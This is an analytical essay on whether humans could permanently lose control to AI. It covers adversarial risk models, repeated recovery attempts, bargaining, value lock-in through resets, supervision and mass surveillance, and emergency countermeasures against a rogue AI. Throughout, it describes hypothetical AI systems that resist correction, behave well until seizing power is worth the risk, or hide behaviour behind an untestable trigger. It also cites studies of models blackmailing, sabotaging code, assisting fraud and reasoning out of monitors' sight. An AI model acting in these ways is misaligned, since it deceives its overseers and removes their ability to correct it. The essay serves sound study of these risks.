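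In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a system that actively resists correction as "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable.

### Defending against chance and against a strategist

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that came from studying nuclear reactor accidents. In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage it would do. Critics objected that terrorists, unlike reactors, choose what to do after looking at the defences.

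An adversary that adapts changes where a defender should spend money. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out the best way to divide a limited budget among several sites. If the danger comes from chance, the defender should concentrate on the priority sites where the money has the greatest effect. If it comes from a strategist, the defender should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

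A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two coastal towns would each lose 100 people in a flood. There is enough money to save 60 lives in one town or 30 in each, and the next storm has a 70% chance of hitting the northern town and a 30% chance of hitting the southern one. If all the money goes north, the expected number of deaths is

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58.

Splitting the money would leave 70 deaths wherever the storm hit, so concentrating it is better. If the threat were instead a saboteur who could flood either town, they would flood the south if all the money went north, and 100 people would die. Splitting the money would limit the deaths to 70.

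Defending is harder if the attacker can investigate before acting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who can carry out one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

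A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, because it is more likely to work. Heavy protection against B would then save 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 for light protection against both. So the defender should choose heavy protection against B.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of success. Protecting only against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, since it does nothing when the attacker switches. Protecting lightly against both now saves

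0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The best defence has changed because the attacker will know something the defender doesn't. Neither plan has become more dangerous in itself, and the defender has learned nothing new about them.

The reversal depends on how much the attacker can learn. If research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B whatever the result, so the defender should still protect against B.

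Brown and Cox also argue that better information can make an attacker less dangerous. If the attacker could research both plans, there would be a 28% chance that neither would work, and the attacker would stay at home. They call this the lowest risk for the defender. But the attacker would give up only attacks that would have failed anyway, so by their own numbers an attack would still succeed 72% of the time. That is the same as when the attacker can research only B, and more than the 60% when no research is possible.

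An attacker's past behaviour can also mislead a defender about which attack to guard against. In a hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, type B attacks were about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks when carried out by the same kind of team. Elite teams succeeded in 91% of their type B attacks and 50% of their type A attacks, and ordinary teams in 10% and 5%. But the attacker had sent most of its elite teams on type A attacks and most of its ordinary teams on type B, so 46% of all type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B. A defender who relied on these overall rates would protect against type A, which could push the attacker towards type B.

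Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that the natural risk is low, because asteroids don't choose when to strike. A few years without an AI catastrophe would be weaker evidence that AI systems are safe. As Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after it was deployed, until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught.

People trying to regain control would have to protect what they needed to rebuild, such as factories, archives, seed stores and trained engineers. One excellent store might serve better than ten poor ones after a natural disaster, but it could be the worst choice against an opponent looking for it. However, both papers cover only a single attack, whereas people who had lost control could try to regain it many times.

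### What happens over many attempts

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from a published source. Suppose people make a series of attempts to regain control, and let *p*ₖ be the chance that attempt number *k* succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed. If the attempts are independent, this is simply the chance that attempt *k* succeeds. The chance that the first *n* attempts all fail is

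(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

If an obstacle doesn't respond, each attempt to overcome it might have roughly the same chance of success. If that chance is 10%, the probability that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. People who keep trying would therefore have about a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once, even though any single attempt will probably fail.

Now suppose the opponent studies each failed attempt and halves the next one's chance of success, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The chance of ever succeeding levels off at about 19%, however long people keep trying, and the first three attempts account for nearly nine-tenths of that.

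Some cases fall in between. If the chance of success on each attempt is 10% divided by the attempt number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), it keeps falling, but people are still certain to succeed eventually.

| Attempts made | Chance stays at 10% | Chance is 10% ÷ attempt number | Chance halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 19% |
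| 50 | 99.5% | 37% | 19% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 19% |

As long as no attempt is certain to succeed, the probability that people fail for ever is above zero if and only if the *p*ₖ have a finite sum. Because 1 − *p* is never larger than *e*⁻ᵖ, the probability that every attempt fails is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the *p*ₖ, which falls to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the chances after some point add up to less than one half. The probability that any of those later attempts succeeds is then also less than one half, and the finite number of earlier attempts could all have failed too. The sum is 20% in the halving case, while in the middle case it grows without limit, although extremely slowly.

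This rule makes it hard to show that a loss would be permanent. If every attempt had even a 0.1% chance of success, people would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 700 attempts, and would eventually succeed if they kept trying. To prevent this, the opponent must keep reducing the chance quickly or stop people from trying at all. If people make ten attempts with a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail, and if nobody can organise an eleventh, that failure is permanent. This doesn't settle whether a dominant institution could guard itself this well for millions of years.

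Eventual success may also come too late to matter. In the middle case, people need about 530 attempts for a 50% chance of success and about five billion for a 90% chance. At one attempt a year, reaching a 90% chance would take roughly as long as the Sun has left.

### Learning, mistakes and bargains

People learn too, which the calculation so far leaves out. Riris and colleagues found that populations that suffered downturns more often tended to withstand later ones better and recover from them more fully. If people's learning raised their chance of success by half after each failed attempt while the opponent's learning halved it, each attempt would have three-quarters the chance of the one before. The chance of ever succeeding would then rise from 19% to about 34%. It would reach 100% only if people learned as fast as the opponent, or nearly as fast.

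The archaeological evidence doesn't show that past societies could keep up with an adversary that adapts. The causes of population decline that Riris and colleagues could identify were mostly environmental, or a mix of environmental and cultural. Farmers who learned to store grain could expect it to work in the next drought too, but an opponent that had seen the stores could destroy them.

People's responses to misbehaviour could teach AI systems to hide it. Carlsmith expects misbehaving AI systems to prompt product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. He thinks such corrections might well be enough to avert catastrophe. But if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. He also worries that AI capabilities might grow too fast for people to gain experience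 with weaker systems first.

Unlike a natural disaster, an adversary can make mistakes, because it acts on information that may be wrong or that people may have planted to deceive it. If its errors leave every attempt at recovery with some fixed chance of success, however small, people will eventually recover if they can make enough attempts. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that an AI could keep people out of power forever. It's less reassuring if the AI also learns from its mistakes, or if it is so much stronger than people that it can make a few without losing control.

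People may also be able to deter an adversary, as Brown and Cox note. A credible announcement that a government has strengthened its bridges might persuade an attacker not to try, but it can't make an earthquake less likely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly argues that resilience could make an AI considering a takeover less sure of success, because people could contain it and cope with the disruption. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway, because it would have little to lose by failing. Carlsmith adds that an AI might lack the "return address" that mutually assured destruction requires. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows where the other's cities are, and an AI with copies in many places might offer no such target.

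Bargaining is the other possibility. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) observes that most conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose people and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins, and the AI has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to people, so any agreement that gives the AI between 50 and 70 leaves both sides better off than fighting.

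Goldstein gives several reasons why people and an AI might fail to agree. They might disagree about who would win. If the AI put its chances at 80% and people put them at 40%, the AI would demand at least 70 while people would offer no more than 50. Such disagreements are more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. The balance of power might also shift. If the AI was growing stronger, people would have reason to doubt that it would honour today's terms next year, and might prefer to fight while they could still win.

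There is also no obvious way to limit the fighting. Human armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them, but an AI might have neither. Goldstein suggests measuring AI systems' capabilities better, limiting how fast those capabilities grow, and giving the systems territory or a place in democratic institutions.

His model covers AI with roughly human-level power, and he says it doesn't apply to a conflict as unequal as that between people and the ants they step on. People can get little by bargaining with an AI that is much stronger than they are. In the example, they can get at most 50, which is their 40% chance of winning times 100, plus the 10 that the AI would lose by fighting. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, they could get at most 2. A share that small might still keep everyone comfortable, but it wouldn't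 restore their control. Bargaining is therefore most useful before people lose their power, or while they are losing it.

Carlsmith considers agreements in which people share power with misaligned systems they can't remove. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and doubts such agreements would last. A system with long-term goals would still have a reason to gain more power, and its presence would give it opportunities to do so.

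### What the AI would need

An AI opposes recovery in this way only if it has lasting goals, notices people's attempts to recover, and has enough power to respond. Without lasting goals, it has no reason to defend its position. Carlsmith says that systems that don't seek power can do a lot of harm, but they won't try to keep their power when people intervene. An AI that completed its task and stopped could leave terrible damage behind, but people could recover as they would from any other disaster.

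An AI that couldn't tell when people were trying to regain control would be more like a virus. It might spread and be very hard to remove, but it couldn't prepare for people's attempts to stop it. To prepare, it would need a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and it would have to use those predictions in its plans.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the evidence by whether each test measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated agency and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supported them but had serious weaknesses. They rated situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the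 strongest study found evidence against it and the positive results might have reflected memorised text. These labels describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities.

The studies covered only models available up to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to the strongest systems now. They also can't settle how a future AI would behave after taking power. Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties.

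Finally, the AI needs enough power to act on what it notices, and how much is enough depends on the people it faces. A modest system might hold its position against scattered groups with hand tools, while a much stronger one might fail against states that had kept their own armies, factories and energy supplies. The AI's advantage would also have to last, or people could wait until it weakened and try again.

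The argument doesn't cover a gradual loss of influence, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies as accidental. For such a loss to be permanent, something other than an adversary would have to prevent recovery.

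## Could an AI-run order keep the same goals for millions of years?

An AI would keep people out of power only as long as it wanted to. If its goals changed after ten thousand years, it might lose interest in ruling, or split into factions that people could play off against each other. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is the most detailed case that such changes could be prevented. They argue that once AGI exists, people could record a complicated goal without losing any detail, and build an AI-run institution that pursued it faithfully until something outside stopped it. They also argue that the institution could last at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

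The argument is meant to show only that an AI-run order could keep the same goals for millions of years, not that this is likely or good. It assumes only AI of roughly human ability. The goal could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons or honouring a particular religion. An institution would use much the same methods to guarantee free elections for a million years as to keep people away from the power stations for that long.

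### Storing a goal

Written rules leave too much out. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, because they didn't record their views in enough detail. An institution with AGI could store a mind instead. If it had whole-brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular person's brain, it could store its founders' minds. Otherwise, the founders could spend years explaining to an AI, case by case, what they meant by "preserving democracy", and then store that AI. Whenever a hard case came up, the institution would start up the stored mind, describe the situation and ask for a ruling.

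### Outvoting errors

Stored data slowly decays, for example when cosmic rays flip bits in a memory chip. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of holding the wrong value for some bit, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

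or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times rarer.

Finnveden worked out a more realistic case in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, after a reader asked what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He based the calculation on a memory chip in which each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A single copy of a bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. If the institution stored three copies of every bit and reset them to the majority value each day, the petabyte would still pick up roughly a million errors. With five copies, there would be a 99.99% chance of no errors. The daily reset corrects isolated errors before enough copies of the same bit flip to change the majority.

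A fire or an earthquake could still destroy all five copies of a bit at once, so Finnveden would also keep the whole store in five places. Even if each place had a 0.1% chance of being lost each day and took a day to replace, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one was always intact. This takes 25 times the original storage. The same reader asked whether that would put the institution at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. Finnveden replied that it would be cheap if the institution protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. The scheme needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware, since a disk left in a vault would eventually lose its magnetism.

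The institution would also need to protect its calculations from errors. It could run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a very long calculation would be feasible.

Majority voting can't correct errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy has a 1% error rate, but a tenth of the errors come from a design fault that affects every copy at once. Five copies would then be wrong together at least 0.1% of the time, about a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent, and a thousand copies would still be wrong at least that often. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger ones. A meteor that hit a computer would destroy every copy inside it. They therefore suggest spreading the copies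 across the Earth and eventually other planets, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Keeping copies of an AI system far apart does not protect against a reasoning flaw that they all share. A reader imagined a civilisation trying to produce as much pleasure as possible, whose AI systems find a convincing argument that a new method would double the output. The argument is wrong, but every system that checks it agrees because they all have the flaw it exploits. Finnveden broadly accepted the point. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation trying to get things right would probably succeed, but he acknowledged that this would remain an open question for any civilisation that wanted to keep thinking about its values.

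### Why goals could drift anyway

Error correction ensures that an AI runs the right program on the right data, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from the program working properly. An AI that manages a power grid has to adjust its habits as it learns about new equipment and new patterns of demand. Learning something new could occasionally change its goals too, if AGI holds values the way people seem to, as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. If its goal were instead stored in a separate file that learning didn't change, the institution could protect that file and avoid most of the problem.

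A goal also depends on the concepts used to state it. Suppose an AI is assigned to protect a town's residents, and people later learn to run copies of human minds on computers. The AI has to decide whether a copy is a resident, and whether a thousand copies of one person count as a thousand residents. Even with its instructions unchanged, it could reach an answer that would have appalled the people who wrote them.

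Some causes of change in human values might not apply to AI. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably in part because such changes were useful to their ancestors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove these causes. They can't rule out drift entirely, so they also ask how an institution could keep its goals if the values of its individual AI systems sometimes changed.

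### Resets, supervisors and forbidden questions

The most direct remedy is to reset each AI regularly to a version that the institution has thoroughly tested, so that its goals have little time to drift. This suits routine work better than long projects. An AI that has spent forty years redesigning a reactor is useful because of what it has learned, which a reset would erase. A copy with much less experience could supervise that AI instead. The copy might not understand every design decision, but it could block anything catastrophic and, if it became suspicious, send the other AI for testing.

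Formation Research accepts that digital systems could preserve their goals this well, but it proposes using restarts to weaken an AI's control. It suggests that an AI forced to restart at regular intervals would repeatedly lose control of whatever it was running. It also proposes adding random noise to the AI's internal settings and designing the AI to wear out. The noise would probably also make the AI worse at its legitimate work, and a built-in restart would fail if the AI could change its own design. A restart also restores the AI's earlier goals, so it would help people only if they could use the interruption to take over.

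For important rulings, the institution could start up many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. It would have reason to suspect drift if the conclusions depended on the order, or if a less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of what a better-informed copy wanted, was confident that the plan broke a rule both had meant never to break. A majority vote among copies with slightly different experience would cancel out most random drift.

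The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated emergencies. The testers would be at least as capable as the system, so they should know which clues might reveal that an emergency was fake. But some situations are impossible to fake. For example, an AI could decide to behave well until it was shown the factors of a particular enormous number, which it could easily check but the testers could not calculate. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervising an AI whenever it meets something unprecedented, and developing tools that read its beliefs and intentions directly from its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote resources to such transparency could eventually achieve it.

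As a last resort, the institution could restrict inquiry. If an argument kept causing the copies to disagree, the institution could settle for a safe but imperfect decision and train simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone. It could ban philosophy and, at the extreme, also halt technological and social change so that no situation arose that the founders hadn't considered. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because nobody would examine it.

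In the online discussion, a reader doubted that anyone could halt philosophy while letting technology continue, because new technology raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. Finnveden answered that an institution could do it by being "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. The reader also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was possible, since a method that sacrificed 99% of the future's value might appeal to nobody.

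Some of these remedies would be cruel if the AI systems could suffer, just as it would be cruel to reset or interrogate a human mind against its will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this problem but set it aside, partly because unscrupulous founders might use the methods anyway.

### Disasters and rivals

If the institution's goals held steady, only something from outside could end it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because the dust they throw up could block sunlight for years and kill crops. An AI civilisation wouldn't need food, and could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared. Germs couldn't infect it. Something like a computer virus might evolve by accident, but error correction would remove most of the copying mistakes that evolution depends on. An asteroid big enough to melt the Earth's surface could destroy the institution, but such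 impacts are extremely rare and it could probably deflect one.

Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun grows hotter, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. By then, the institution could have moved to a few nearby solar systems, close enough for messages between them to take only a few years.

People who wanted to regain control would be a different threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it. Because AI systems do all its essential work, people couldn't bring it down by going on strike. They would have to attack it, and the institution could have far more loyal AI systems than there were people. In principle, it could assign one to watch each person all the time.

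They priced the computing power for one human-level watcher at about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 a year. A watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces in a year. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold in a decade, and they expect AGI to make the world much richer. After a hundredfold fall, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year.

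They doubt that anything so extreme would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could destroy it, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space where they could grow strong unobserved. It probably wouldn't need to police opinions, since its soldiers and officials would be AI systems whose loyalty didn't depend on what people thought. But it would need to have the best AI or ban anything better, because its own systems couldn't easily tell what a much cleverer one was planning. They are most uncertain about hacking, since a highly centralised world might fall to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

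The institution would sometimes make mistakes, but they expect it to learn from them, making each attempt to overthrow it less likely to succeed than the last. This is hard to reconcile with halting inquiry to prevent drift. An institution that had stopped learning would have to prevent further attempts altogether, or one would eventually succeed.

A stable institution need not disempower anyone. Its founders could design it to make revolution impossible but still let people change its policies by voting.

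### How sure the argument is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more confident about some steps than others.

| Step | Their confidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a goal without errors | "Solid" | Errors that all the copies share |
| Building AI with the intended goal | They suspect it is achievable with enough time and effort | Developers deploy AGI before they can do it |
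| Preventing drift | More likely than not | A cause of drift that nobody has thought of |
| Surviving disasters and suppressing rivals | "Solid" | Aliens, hacking, the end of usable energy, unforeseen physical events |

They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. A million years is several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

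Stability is harder to maintain over longer periods. A civilisation that froze its technology too early would be unable to leave the Earth, and one that kept developing technology would have to keep learning. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, ignoring aliens. They consider the case that this is at least plausible fairly robust, and put the probability that it is feasible at no less than 20%.

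Aliens are the exception they take most seriously, because an alien civilisation might already be stronger than the institution when the two met. But the models they consider best suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour aliens. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled them all by then would never meet a new rival.

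### Would competition keep things changing?

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including the deaths of leaders, the turnover of generations and governments' limited ability to see what people are doing. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad.

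Karnofsky describes several ways this competition might end. The first country to automate scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over the others within months. The great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Even if competition continued, the outcome might be predictable, with the most ambitious and hardest-working digital beings populating most of the galaxy. That future could leave people without control even if no institution had fixed anyone's goals. He says he is far from confident about any of this.

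Finnveden agrees that rival powers could prevent lock-in. But he sees a real chance that they would set up a joint institution to enforce a compromise, or that each would become stable separately and their dealings would become predictable. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how powers that don't trust each other's promises might set up such an institution. They could design AI systems with the goal of upholding the agreement and give those systems the weapons to enforce it. Each side would have to be sure that the AI had the agreed goals. The powers wouldn't need to achieve permanent stability at once, since an institution built to last a few decades could use that time to make itself last a few centuries.

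The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's warning in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that whoever controls AGI might fix their values for ever. Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but its values change too, and it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning can't affect. He thinks a permanent ruler might emerge only if a single AI very quickly became more capable than everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he argues, the ruler would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

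*AGI and Lock-in* relies on resets and supervision as well as immortality, because the values of AI systems might shift. Cities have nothing like these safeguards. A city can't bring back its council of 1900, unchanged, to rule on today's disputes. The comparison with software is still a good one, because an old program is easy to restore but hard to make useful again once everything around it has changed. An institution that kept the world from changing would avoid that problem, but one that explored space and improved its technology would keep facing it. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the case for a trillion stable years more than the case for a few million. His point about aliens would also leave such an order about a billion years.

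### Can anyone give an AI lasting goals?

The scheme depends on being able to build AI with the intended goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than developers do now. It could make do with human-level AI whose goals were close enough to its own. It could also ban any misaligned AI that worked faster or more cheaply, and study a single system for as long as it liked, which today's developers can't do because they have competitors.

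Recent experiments suggest that training can instil values that carry over to new situations, but not reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well and also improved the model's behaviour on a broader assessment.

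Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI systems behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate in one test fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller type of model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of reward-based training. This is the closest any of this evidence comes to a test of drift, but it was a mild test because the later stage itself rewarded harmless behaviour. Some findings also suggest that the values were attached to a character that the model didn't fully identify with. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

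OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, it made little difference whether the documents had shown AI behaving well or badly. If ordinary further training can erase values that quickly, an institution whose AI systems kept learning for a million years would need resets and supervisors to keep the same goals.

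Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes it harder to supervise by reading what it writes, so tools that inspect a model's internal activity are more urgent. His team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. The supervisors in *AGI and Lock-in* would need something much closer to full understanding, although they would have many AGI copies to do the work.

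Models from 2026 still misbehave when they act on their own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. But AI may speed up the search for fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests already existed for all ten failures, whereas a gradual shift in values might be a failure that nobody had thought to measure. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that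 most current models were "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether an AI would keep its goals for even a century, but they do make it doubtful that anyone could now choose a goal and be sure an AI had it. Founders who can't instil their goals in AI can't use it to make those goals permanent, but humans could still lose power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue, and misaligned AI systems would more likely end up ruling the world.

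A misaligned AI in control could copy itself and correct errors as easily as an aligned one. But nobody would have designed its goals to last, and it would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a more capable successor. Failure to solve alignment therefore makes people more likely to lose control, but makes it less certain that whatever replaces them would keep the same goals for millions of years.

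## Could people take control back from a misaligned AI?

People's chances of taking control back from a misaligned AI would depend mainly on how much the AI still needed them.

### Partial and complete takeover

In a partial takeover, misaligned AI systems hold great power, but people still run things the systems need, such as power plants, chip factories and armies. In a complete takeover, machines do all of that work and can also repair and replace each other. Suppose an AI controls a country's banks and communications, but human crews still deliver fuel to the power stations and repair the turbines. If the crews stopped work for long enough, the AI's computers would lose power. Once robots could do the crews' jobs, a strike would no longer cut off that power.

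Some kinds of leverage work faster than others. Cutting the electricity stops a data centre once its backup supply runs out. Withholding chips takes years to have much effect because the AI can keep using the ones it has, but it limits the AI's growth and eventually weakens it as those chips wear out. Soldiers can seize a data centre in a day if they know where it is and the AI doesn't control their weapons.

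| What the AI needs from people | What people could do | What would remove the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Cut the supply to data centres | Automated power stations, fuel deliveries and repairs |
| New chips | Stop making or shipping them | Automated factories, with automated mines and suppliers behind them |
| Protection from attack | Refuse to defend the AI, or attack it | Robots and drones that obey the AI |
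| Money and trade | Freeze its accounts and refuse to deal with it | An economy in which AI systems can get what they need from each other |

Leverage also depends on enough people using it together. If an AI needed only 5% of the world's computing power, it could keep running even if the operators of 90% of that power switched off their machines. The AI could pay, deceive or threaten the remaining operators. Cutting power to data centres would also hurt people, since hospitals and water pumps often share the same grid.

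An AI would have to automate a long chain of work before it could do without people, because power stations need spare parts, and making the parts takes machine tools, metal and mines. But people could lose most of their leverage before then, because an AI with an army of robots could force engineers to keep its chip factories open.

### Three emergency measures

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers, so people have already lost much of the leverage they would have in a partial takeover.

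The most drastic measure is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and data centres may be especially well shielded. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. The damage to power and communications would be enormous, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses could also hurt people more than the AI, which might have backups and shielded robots. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for success may be extremely unlikely to hold at once.

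Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. But the internet has few central points that one government could switch off, and many of the companies that run it are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the main exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and would probably slow traffic without stopping it. A capable AI might also find other ways to communicate. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, emergency services and other essential systems. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without using the internet to coordinate.

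The remaining option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. If people restricted a hunter enough to keep it under control, it might be too weak to win, and without the restrictions it could become a second rogue AI. The hunter might have a big advantage because people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. That advantage would disappear if the rogue AI already controlled the data centres.

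Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning for it together. This doesn't show that people would be helpless in a partial takeover, because he deliberately left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI and local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He notes that local measures would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if authorities could identify specific targets.

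### Finding out who is attacking

People would first have to realise that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which current and former officials, along with policy analysts, played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had happened around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

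The participants wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

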